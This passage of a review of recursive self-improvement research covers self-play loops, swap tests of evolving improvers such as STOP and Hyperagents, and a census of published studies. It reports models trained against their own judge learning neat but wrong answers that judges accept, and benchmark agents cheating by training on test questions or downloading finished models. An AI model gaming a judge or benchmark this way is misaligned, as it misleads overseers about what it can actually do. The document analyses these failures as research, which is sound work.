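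| Absolute Zero | Exercises and solutions | A Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Exercises and solutions | Agreement among the model's answers |

In all six experiments, people also supplied the base model and the training algorithm and decided when to stop. "Zero" in the last two names means that the training used no human-written exercises, but the models had already learned most of what they knew about programming and mathematics from human text.

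Newer work tries to extend self-play to writing and other open-ended tasks, where a code interpreter can't check the answers. One example is G-Zero, a 2026 system from R-Zero's lead author and colleagues. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes G-Zero's design as a way to avoid models learning to game the judge that scores them.

### Why the loops stall

One cause is that the data become narrower. Suppose a model uses some unusual method in 1% of its answers, and the next version trains only on 100 answers sampled from that model. The chance that none of the 100 uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next version will rarely or never use the method, and later versions will have few or no examples to learn it from. Other rare methods disappear in the same way, so the model's answers grow more alike even if all of them are correct.

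Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite several studies in which repeated training on generated data narrowed a model's output or made it worse. Keeping only high-scoring answers speeds up the narrowing, because it favours whatever already works. Other researchers found that the damage is much smaller when each round adds generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. R-Zero penalizes the challenger, the model that writes questions, when its questions resemble one another.

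The second cause is that a model can learn from its own answers only if checking them is easier than producing them. A completed sudoku takes seconds to check and much longer to solve. But checking the answer to an arithmetic word problem usually means solving the problem again, and a model that couldn't solve it the first time may not notice its mistake.

The effect of a weak check is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, T the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers, the share that are correct is

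aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

When a model trains on its own answers, a checker can select which ones to keep. If the checker accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the model trains on answers no better than its average. If 20% of the model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 96% of those and 5% of the wrong ones, 83% of the accepted answers would be correct. If it accepts 65% of the wrong ones, only 27% would be correct.

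Those last numbers are close to the results of Zhou's experiment, in which a small model answered 21% of its questions correctly and then judged its own answers. It accepted 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

### Answers that convince the judge

Zhou trained a model, Qwen3-4B, against such a judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference. A training program then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions, using an answer key that neither the judge nor the training program ever used.

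The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a control run, Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between accuracy and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed, so the problem came from the judge's reward. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly set out and, on average, shorter than before, but their arithmetic was wrong.

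A researcher who saw only the judge's scores would have reported a large improvement. Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in training, and they accepted the new errors too, so switching judges would have helped less than one might hope. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the published error rates for one training run. The last column estimates λ, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng use to measure how far an audit shares the training judge's bias.

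| Judge | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) | Apparent gain (points) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 72 | 92 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 85 | 19 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 80 | 15 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81 | 93 | 12 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 58 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Answer key | 21 | 20 | −1 | 0 |

The estimate divides each judge's error about the gain by the training judge's error. Every language model in the table would have scored the system as improved on questions that were new to it, when it had not improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Zhou's result as an example of a bias that crosses model families, and the table gives a rough idea of the size of that bias. Using an auditor from a different company removed between about 40% and 75% of the error, but neither auditor came close to matching the answer key.

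Requiring several judges to agree didn't solve the problem. A panel drawn from three model families, which accepted an answer only when all its judges did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in that run. When Zhou trained the model against such a panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted more of them.

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is usually right. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. Zhou deliberately held accuracy down in the main experiment, so the result doesn't show that all self-judged training is worthless. Low accuracy doesn't always lead to the failure either. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, it appeared in three of five runs. But a self-improving system is supposed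 to work on problems it often gets wrong, where the gap can be large.

For problems with a definite answer, Zhou found that a judge accepts 1.2% of wrong answers if it must write down its own answer before using the one it is judging, compared with 72% if it is only told to recompute the answer. Zhou also used a version of this check as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the candidate answer. This eliminated the false gains, with no wrong answers accepted out of about 380, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

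It also works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. Here the judge could solve 93% of the problems because, unlike the model it was judging, it could reason at length. A model has no such advantage when it judges its own answers to problems at the limit of what it can do with all its resources. An interpreter or an experiment can still give new information on such problems, which is probably why Absolute Zero's approach looks more durable than R-Zero's.

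### Agents that train another model

In the experiments so far, the model has written the data and a fixed program has done the training. PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that can write and run code can take over more of the work, including the choice of training method. The agent gets a small open base model, a target benchmark, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, point out that the agent chooses the data and the training algorithm but that people choose the benchmark and how it is scored.

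In the results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, brought the small models to an average of 23.2%. The developers' own general-use versions of those models averaged 51.1%. The agents did better when they could specialize. One raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. Developers have released considerably stronger models since March, so these averages are out of date.

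RSIBench-Data gives agents the narrower job of revising their strategy for producing training data, using the scores of partly trained models and records of how those models behaved. A fixed service does the evaluation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that people would still have to design a new evaluation to move either setup to a new field.

These tasks resemble the work of an engineer at an AI company more than self-modification. In the notation used for agents, an agent (θ_A, Σ_A) changes the weights θ_B of a different model, while its own θ_A and Σ_A don't change. The trained model doesn't do the next round of training, and usually couldn't, since a model with a few billion parameters and a high score on one benchmark can't run a ten-hour research project.

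The loop would close if an agent trained a successor to its own base model, then ran on that successor to train the next one. This would require the skills that PostTrainBench measures, so rising scores are relevant to whether it can happen. But those scores would reflect developers releasing agents that are better at training models, rather than an agent improving through the training it did. Closing the loop would also require access to the agent's own weights and far more computation than one chip can supply in ten hours. AI companies have both, and their use of models in their own training pipelines is the nearest thing to such a loop.

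## Controlled tests of whether the improver gets better

If a company used each of its models to train the next and the benchmark scores kept rising, the scores alone wouldn't show whether the models were getting better at training successors. The same problem arises with an agent that edits its own scaffold, since each round can change both the improver and the system it is improving. Since 2023 a few teams have run experiments that separate the two. Several found that a later improver does better than an earlier one from the same starting point, but there is hardly any evidence that this advantage grows from round to round.

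### Two explanations for the same scores

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two versions of a system, A and B. Both score zero on the benchmark, but any improver, good or bad, raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8 on average. For instance, B might already solve most of the tasks but print its answers in the wrong format, while A can't solve them at all. If a run passes through A early and B later, the later improver looks eight times as good as the early one, even though swapping them wouldn't change the average gains.

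| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.1 | Not observed |
| Starting from B | Not observed | 0.8 |

The run fills only two of the four cells. The earlier improver gained 0.1 starting from A, and the later one gained 0.8 starting from B. Two explanations fit these results. If only the starting system matters, the later improver would also gain 0.1 from A, and the earlier one would gain 0.8 from B. If only the improver matters, the later improver would gain 0.8 from A.

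In general, write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a given budget. The later improver is better at s if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

A run measures only g(S₀, I₀), g(S₁, I₁) and so on, because it always pairs a system with the improver of the same round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the system's state fully determines its improver, such measurements can't reveal the difference, however many runs there are and wherever they start. Comparing only rounds with equal scores doesn't help, since A and B have equal scores. In a real loop, chance may lead two runs to the same system with different improvers, which would give some information. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own edits comes close to the case in the proof.

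A swap test measures one of the missing cells by giving both improvers the same budget and identical copies of one starting system. In the example, both improvers would gain 0.1 when starting from A, so the apparent advantage would vanish. The copies must be identical apart from the improver, because two systems with the same score can differ as much as A and B do.

The result of such a test applies only to the starting systems used. An improver may have become better at refining a good agent and worse at repairing a broken one, so it is safer to use several starting systems. These systems also need room for improvement. AIDE²'s test of a discovered agent as the rewriter was inconclusive, and its starting point may have lacked that room.

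A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one, as in the DGM's comparison with a version without self-improvement. This can show whether letting the improver change leads to a better final system, but not which improver is better when both start from the same point.

### STOP

STOP, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, was probably the first system built on a language model to undergo a swap test. Its improver is a short program. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks the language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code. The score of a rewritten improver is the average result when it works on other programs:

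score(I) = average, over a set of tasks, of the score of the program that I returns

In STOP, the original and rewritten improvers work on the same tasks from the same initial solutions, so comparing them is a swap test. STOP selects directly for skill at improving programs, while the DGM favours agents that solve tasks well.

With GPT-4 as the language model, the rewritten improvers produced better programs on average than the original. With weaker models they produced worse ones, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the overall result as mixed. One possible reason is that a bad edit to the improver also affects later edits, so mistakes do more harm than in an ordinary loop. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, add that STOP's creators didn't consider it full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

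### How a hyperagent works

If a second agent revised the handwritten step that tells the DGM's agents what to improve, a third would be needed to revise the second, and so on without end. In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues avoid this by putting the solver and the improver into one Python program, and the improver can edit any part of it, including its own code. They call the program a hyperagent and the full system DGM-Hyperagents, because the system keeps the DGM's archive of earlier agents.

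The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its solver sends the task to a frozen language model once and returns the response. Its improver has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round, the improver receives the location of the code, the results of earlier rounds, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to change any part of the code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the system on four kinds of work:

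- **Coding:** the agent solves tasks from Polyglot.
- **Paper review:** the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- **Robotics:** the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that reinforcement learning can train it. The loop uses the task of walking forward. The held-out test asks for a function that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible.
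- **Mathematics grading:** the agent grades solutions to olympiad problems. The researchers reserved this work for testing whether an improver's skill carries over to a new field.

Being able to edit the improver gave no advantage in coding. The median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original DGM, whose creators wrote its fixed instructions for coding, scored slightly higher on both.

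Those instructions don't suit other fields, where the results differed much more. The table shows median held-out scores over five runs of 100 rounds each. The system worked on both fields in each run.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
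| DGM with its coding instructions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions that researchers rewrote for each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is weaker evidence of a better improver than it looks, because it isn't a swap test. The evaluation procedure may also have widened the gap. An agent that failed a short initial test in either robotics or paper review received zero for all its remaining training tasks in both fields, so progress in robotics added little to its score until it could also handle paper review.

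DGM-Hyperagents didn't do significantly better than the DGM customized with rewritten instructions. Its main achievement here was finding for itself roughly what the researchers would otherwise have supplied by hand. It may have gone further in robotics, where its agents nearly always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while the customized DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall.

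### Moving an improver to a new field

To measure an improver's skill separately from the solver's, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define improvement@k. An improver M starts with a solver A and may produce up to k new solvers, each based on A or one of its descendants. The researchers choose the best of these on validation tasks and then run it on test tasks:

improvement@k = test score of the chosen solver − test score of A

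M can't edit itself during this test. The measure therefore reflects how good M already is, and not how good it might become.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robotics. They favoured hyperagents whose descendants had improved a lot, and gave less credit for improvements that came many rounds later. Each hyperagent then had 50 attempts to produce a good mathematics grader. A grader is given the problem, a candidate's solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and predicts the mark that human experts gave. Its score is the share of marks it predicts correctly.

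The transferred hyperagents had a median improvement@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original one. But the solver moved to the new field along with the improver, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose analysis predates the latest revision of the paper, declined to count this as a swap test. Both solvers initially scored about zero at grading, but one might still have been easier to improve, like system B in their example.

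The revision of 3 November 2026 answers this objection by moving each part separately. The table shows the median improvement@50 for all four combinations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original solver | Transferred solver |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Transferred improver | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The left-hand column shows a swap test. Both improvers started from the same solver and had 50 attempts each, and the intervals are far apart. This is strong evidence that the evolved improver was better from that starting point. The transferred solver can't explain the difference because neither arm used it.

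The value of the transferred solver is less clear. Moving it alone seems to do little, given the median of 0.100, but the interval reaches 0.560, so at least one of the five runs must have gained that much. With the transferred improver, the choice of solver made almost no difference.

Five runs is also a small sample. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the full transfer beat the original hyperagent (p < 0.05, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). If they paired the five runs, a one-sided test could reach that threshold only if the transferred hyperagent scored higher in all five pairs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32, and a two-sided test could not reach it at all. The budgets allow the same number of attempts, but an evolved improver may use more computation on each one.

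The researchers also transferred agents from the customized DGM runs in the same two fields. Their median improvement@50 was 0.0, with an interval up to 0.010. Those runs had apparently depended for their success on instructions that people rewrote for each field. The DGM's instruction step, which stayed fixed during the transfer test, may also have held these agents back.

### What the evolved improvers had learned

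Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to two features that the hyperagents added to themselves. One is a program that records every version's score and computes a trend as the average of the latest five scores minus the average of the five before. The other is a store of notes that the improver consults before its next edit.

In one run on paper review, version 55 was the most accurate at 63%, but it accepted only 25% of papers. Version 64 was slightly less accurate at 61% but more balanced, accepting 53%. The improver recorded both results in its notes and planned to combine the critical reasoning of version 55 with the balance of version 64. A subsequent change overcorrected, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. In its next note, the improver identified the overcorrection and proposed explicit criteria for rejection.

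None of this depends on the subject of the papers, so it could plausibly help with mathematics grading too. But the explanation comes from reading the hyperagents' code and notes, not from removing the two features and repeating the transfer.

### A starting score of zero

The gain of 0.620 probably overstates how much better the improver had become. The original solver scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score didn't measure how well the language model can grade. Once an improver fixes the format, the score can jump to reflect the model's existing ability. The original improver usually failed to do this in 50 attempts, so the difference in skill is real, but much of it may be skill at fixing a single kind of fault.

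The transferred improvers had also encountered this fault before. Their runs on paper review had begun with a solver that returned answers in the wrong format, so they may have learned to check the output format first. That would be useful for an improver, especially in this test, but it is much narrower than a general ability to make agents better.

A swap test would be more informative if it started from a solver that already works. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did one such run, in which a transferred improver worked on the published grading agent ProofAutoGrader. After 200 rounds, the grader's test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while its average error in marks barely changed. These are modest gains on a strong starting system. Crediting them to the improver's earlier evolution would require a comparison run in which the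 original improver gets the same grader and the same number of rounds.

### MetaRSI and Skill∞

The later improver also did better in two other systems, by smaller margins. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change itself by producing training data, editing its scaffold or retraining its weights. One agent decides the order of these changes and rewrites the procedures for proposing them. A higher-level agent revises the scheduling policy after each completed series of changes. The same model fills every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger outside model.

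In the swap test, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe it, the researchers made two copies of one released system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and sealed test data. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. That advantage of 2.3 points, or nearly 50%, is far smaller than the one in *Hyperagents*, but both improvers made real progress, so the result doesn't depend on an original improver that could barely make any. The result comes from only one pair of copies, so luck may have affected it.

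In Skill∞, the improver is a written procedure. A "skill" is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it seems useful. One agent writes skills for particular tasks by following a "meta-skill", a skill for improving skills. It studies earlier attempts, diagnoses failures in the logs, writes one or two candidate revisions, tests them, submits them to an independent reviewer and decides whether to go on. The agent can apply the same procedure to the meta-skill itself.

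The system judges a meta-skill by what it produces. For a meta-skill m and a practice problem q, which supplies a starting skill and some tasks, the gain is

gain(m, q) = score of the skill that m produces − score of the starting skill

The score of m is the average gain over the practice problems, so Skill∞ selects directly for skill at improving, as STOP does.

Tao and colleagues then used the original and refined meta-skills to write skills for the 83 tasks of SkillsBench, a benchmark of varied agent work. Both meta-skills were tested with the same model and starting skills, and with a limit of four candidates per skill. The comparison has the form of a swap test, although the researchers present it as a test of what self-improvement contributes. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with five attempts per task.

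| Field | Tasks | Original meta-skill | Refined meta-skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 14 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| Natural science | 14 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Finance | 9 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Office work | 14 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Media | 9 | 62.2 | 84.4 |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 68.0 | 92.0 |
| All | 83 | 55.9 | 60.7 |

The overall percentages correspond to 232 and 252 successes in 415 attempts. Four tasks going from always failing to always passing would account for the 20 extra successes. The refined meta-skill did worse in three of the eight fields, and more than half of the successes it gained were in media and mathematics, which together have only 14 tasks. The most likely explanation is that the improver got better, but the result would be more convincing if the gains were spread more evenly across fields.

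The original improver was already a competitive baseline, since its 55.9% was slightly above the 54.5% of SkillEvolver, an earlier method with a fixed meta-skill. Tao and colleagues attribute the further gain to a stricter standard of evidence. Under the refined meta-skill, a fault counts as fixed only if the new skill leads to visible progress on it in a test, since a skill can easily mention a problem without solving it. Refining the meta-skill cost about as much as writing eleven ordinary skills. Spread over the 83 tasks, that adds about 13% to the cost of the refined arm, so extra spending seems unlikely to explain much of the difference.

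### MetaSkill-Evolve's frozen comparison

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also lets a system rewrite the instructions for its own improver, but tests this by comparing whole runs. A fast loop edits a task skill in every round. A slow loop, which runs every second round by default, rewrites five files of instructions for diagnosing a failure, choosing which past experience to consult, setting how many revisions to try, deciding what to change and making the edit. The comparison run has only the fast loop.

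| Benchmark | Fast loop only | Both loops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 48.94 | 55.32 | 6.38 |
| SealQA | 37.21 | 45.26 | 8.05 |
| ALFWorld | 92.31 | 94.23 | 1.92 |

Wang and colleagues credit the differences to the slow loop, but the fast-loop version was also limited to one revision per round and couldn't borrow ideas from other branches of the search. Either restriction could lower its score even if rewriting the improver didn't help. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the difference is one episode in 52.

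Another of their experiments is a reason to doubt the OfficeQA result, which concerns questions about office documents. The main run had five rounds and updated the improver twice. When Wang and colleagues ran six rounds with three updates, the score was 48.94, the same as the fast loop had reached alone. They say the two settings should not be expected to match. But if one more round and one more update can remove the entire advantage, a single run of each version is not enough to establish it.

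### Whether improver gains grow

To show compounding, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the last by a growing margin. Most of these experiments compare only two improvers, so they can't show a trend.

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In each round, its improver chooses whether to retrain the solver's model, rewrite the solver's scaffold or have the solver revise its answers. The improver then writes down what it learned and uses it in later rounds. The researchers applied the original improver and its four successors to the same initial solver, built on Qwen3-4B. The last column averages the gains over the three kinds of work.

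| Improver | What it changed | Coding | Tool use | Search questions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 48.3 | 29.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Original | Scaffold | 48.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 | 3.6 |
| After 1 round | Scaffold | 46.3 | 31.2 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| After 2 rounds | Model weights | 67.9 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 10.3 |
| After 3 rounds | Answers | 67.1 | 31.8 | 50.6 | 12.3 |
| After 4 rounds | Scaffold | 68.9 | 30.8 | 54.1 | 13.8 |

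The improver's gain was nearly four times as large after four rounds as at the start, which is evidence that the improver got better. But most of the increase came from the second update, which added about 7 points. The first made no real difference, and the last two added about 2 and 1.5. If the improvement were compounding, these increments would grow. Four increments are too few to rule out compounding over a longer run, especially since the improvers made different kinds of change.

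This comparison is also less controlled than the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't say that each improver had the same budget. When an improver chose to work on answers, the solver got an extra attempt at each test task, which may explain part of the gain after three rounds.

The improver in RSIFlow runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than the one it improves. When the researchers tried three models as the improver, the gain over five rounds on a coding benchmark ranged from 4.9 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 24.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. How good the improver was therefore depended heavily on the choice of model, which people made and the loop couldn't change.

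In another experiment in *Hyperagents*, the improvers could keep editing themselves while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began with the original hyperagent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. With more rounds and the freedom to change its improver, the original hyperagent had nearly caught up, so the earlier evolution mostly gave the transferred ones a head start.

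A compounding process should instead widen the gap, unless the task leaves no room for it. That may have been the case here, since ProofAutoGrader, which people designed for this task, scored 0.670. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that gains become harder at higher scores and see the result as support for the possibility of compounding, but they say their experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

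These experiments provide reasonable support for improver gain. With the base model fixed, a system can develop a better procedure for improving agents than the one people gave it, and the new procedure can work in a field where it wasn't developed. In that limited respect, some current systems do what Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI requires. The clearest gain came from an improver that could barely do the job at first, and new improvers beat capable original ones by a few points. Compounding lacks comparable support, and the one series with several generations of improvers looks more like a large step followed by smaller ones.

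## What a count of published studies shows

Only a handful of studies test improvers directly, so they can't show how researchers usually support a claim of recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tried to measure this in October 2026 with what they call a census of 114 studies. They recorded whether each study claimed a better final system, gains that accumulate or a better improver, and which tests it reported. Most of the studies tested whether the final system was better than the initial one. Far fewer checked whether the loop would work a second time, and only a few ran a swap test.

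### How the census works

The count started with the 173 arXiv records that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. To qualify, a study had to run a loop that proposes and keeps changes, report an experiment on the result, and claim an improvement. Studies whose loops failed could also qualify. These rules removed 59 records, mostly theory, surveys, position papers, and benchmarks with no improving system of their own. Of the 114 studies left, the main results cover the 90 that call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 use the phrase only as motivation, for instance by calling their work a step towards it.

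For each study, the researchers answered 30 questions, such as whether the evaluation tasks were also used to choose the final version. A language model first read the papers, proposed an answer to every question and cited the passage that supported it. A person who couldn't see those answers then answered the same questions for 30 randomly chosen studies. The person's answers differed from the model's in 177 of 900 cases. A third reader, who didn't know which answer came from whom, settled each disagreement and chose the person's answer 174 times and the model's 3 times.

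Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the settled answers for 29 of these studies and dropped the other one as ineligible. They also clarified the rules that had caused trouble and recoded the affected items in the remaining 85 studies, again with the model's help. Another person independently coded all the comparisons between improvers. Nobody checked the model's other answers for the 85 studies one by one.

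### What the 90 studies report

| Test | Studies | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 81 | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 | 60% |
| Such evaluations, full or partial, across rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43% |
| Comparison with a non-recursive method at a matched budget | 33 | 37% |
| At least two complete runs of the loop, each evaluated beyond its development tasks | 20 | 22% |
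| A control run with the feedback removed or randomized | 17 | 19% |

The first two rows differ by 27 studies. Of these, 14 also used the evaluation tasks for selection, for example when a team picked its best checkpoint by the score it then published. Another 5 held out the tasks for only part of their main result, and 8 didn't report how the evaluation tasks related to the loop.

Of the 90 studies, 73% report a single run of the loop or don't give the number of runs. Cost is a likely reason, since one run of the DGM on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Only 6 studies combine repeated runs, evaluation across rounds and a comparison at a matched budget.

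Half the studies (45) claim that gains accumulate from round to round. Of these, 27 tested successive versions on tasks other than those used in development. Another 4 reported only repeated runs, which can't show accumulation, and the remaining 14 reported neither.

In 52 of the 90 studies, the loop changed part of the system that ran it, and in 25 it changed a component that the system used later. In the other 13, about one in seven, it improved a separate target, so these "recursively self-improving" systems are ordinary optimizers that don't change themselves.

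### When development scores and outside tests disagree

The published results of 64 of the 90 studies don't allow a comparison between development scores and an outside evaluation. In 22 of the remaining 26, the researchers reported some development gain that carried over only partly or not at all to the outside evaluation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that this is not a failure rate. Some of the cases concern a baseline or a discarded variant, and researchers probably have more reason to discuss two sets of scores when they differ.

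One of the clearest cases of shrinking gains is ECG-RSI, which trains a model to read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. Each gain was less than a quarter of the one before, so r, the ratio of successive gains, was well below 1. In DataFoundry, a data-preparation system, an additional round lowered the score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

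Luck in selection also inflates scores in practice. Athanor is a system that automates the later stages of model training, and its developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, which would happen only about half the time if first scores were unbiased. The calculation for a worthless loop predicts this pattern, although here it affects the size of the gains and doesn't imply that they were all spurious.

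### Claims of a better improver

Only 26 of the 90 studies claim that their improver gets better. The other 64 use "recursive self-improvement" in a looser sense, like that of the survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), which defines it as a process in which a system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version for later work and further improvement. An ordinary optimization loop can meet that definition but wouldn't meet the standard of Wu, Xu and colleagues, who require gains to strengthen the capacity for later gains.

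Of the 26 studies, 23 report some comparison that involves the improver.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test at a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a stated matched budget | 3 |
| A whole run with a changing improver against one with a fixed improver | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four in the first row are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. Sivia, which learns to draw, did better with its learned updater than with its initial one when both worked on the same starting skill. MASS is harder to interpret because a single model does its tasks, evaluates the results and optimizes the workflow. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that MASS's results over two cycles combine changes to all these roles. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests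 fell slightly, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. STOP's results were also mixed, so MetaRSI and Sivia have the clearest positive results of the four.

The count of four also leaves out some relevant tests. Two more of the 90 studies ran a swap test at a matched budget but didn't claim a better improver, so they aren't among the 26. One of them is AIDE², and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes its result as inconclusive. *Hyperagents* falls outside the search, and its swap test appeared only in its November 2026 revision.

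The reported results are suspiciously one-sided. The proposed system came out ahead in 22 of the 23 comparisons. Only 1 of the 90 studies reports that its loop failed to deliver the intended improvement, and 6 more report mixed results. Researchers are presumably more likely to publish loops that work. A count of published tests can't correct for this, so the number of favourable results is weaker evidence than the few well-controlled results.

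### Which way the errors push

The human coder's 30 studies were a random sample, so the settled answers for the 29 that remained should resemble those for the other 85, apart from chance differences, but on several items they don't. The table includes the studies that use the phrase only as motivation.

| Item | 29 studies with settled answers | 85 other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond development tasks | 83% | 94% |
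| Tasks unused for any selection | 41% | 64% |
| Comparison at a matched budget | 34% | 32% |
| Two or more evaluated runs | 14% | 25% |
| Control with feedback removed or randomized | 28% | 15% |
| Presented scope wider than what was tested | 55% | 19% |

The model apparently credited too many studies with clean held-out tests and missed many cases where a paper claimed more than its experiments supported. The 60% figure for clean held-out tests is therefore probably too high. Among the 22 studies in the sample that call their own system recursively self-improving, the share was 45%. The census may also undercount control runs, which would make the research look worse than it is. With only 29 studies, the correct figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval around the 41% is 26% to 59%.

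The items also differ in how reliably people and the model can code them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measure this with Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For repeated runs, the model and the person agreed on 97% of the studies, with κ = 0.87. For tasks unused in selection, they agreed on 67%, but chance would give about half, so κ was only 0.36. For comparisons at a matched budget, κ was 0.25. When the third reader settled the disagreements, the total for matched-budget comparisons fell only from 38% to 34% of the sample, because errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. The published 37% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the group, although the labels for individual studies are unreliable.

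The finding that few studies repeated their runs holds up well. Of the 29 studies, 10 had a clean held-out test but no repeated runs, and only 2 had repeated runs but no clean held-out test (p = 0.04). A person coded the swap tests separately, so their count doesn't depend on the model's first pass. The count is small, though. If the 26 studies are treated as a sample of research practice, the 95% interval for the true share of studies with a swap test runs from 6% to 34%.

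The census can also err in the opposite direction, because it records only what papers describe. A team that ran its loop five times but mentioned only one run counts as having one. The true number of repeated runs must therefore be at least as high as the reported number, and an unreported control did not necessarily fail, though readers still can't use results that nobody has described.

The effect of searching for a phrase is harder to predict. The search missed the DGM and SEAL papers, which use other terms. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng applied the same items to 20 well-known works selected by Wu, Xu and colleagues, 18 of which the search had not found. Of these 20, 45% had a clean held-out test, 25% had repeated runs and 20% had a comparison at a matched budget. Eight claimed a better improver, but only STOP included a swap test. Papers that don't use the phrase therefore have these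 gaps too, although 20 selected works can't establish how common the gaps are among such papers.

The census also consists mostly of very recent papers, with 64 of the 90 studies appearing after the end of August 2026. These newer studies were more likely than the older ones to have a clean held-out test (66% against 46%) and repeated runs (25% against 15%). Practice may be improving, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

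### Where the surveys agree

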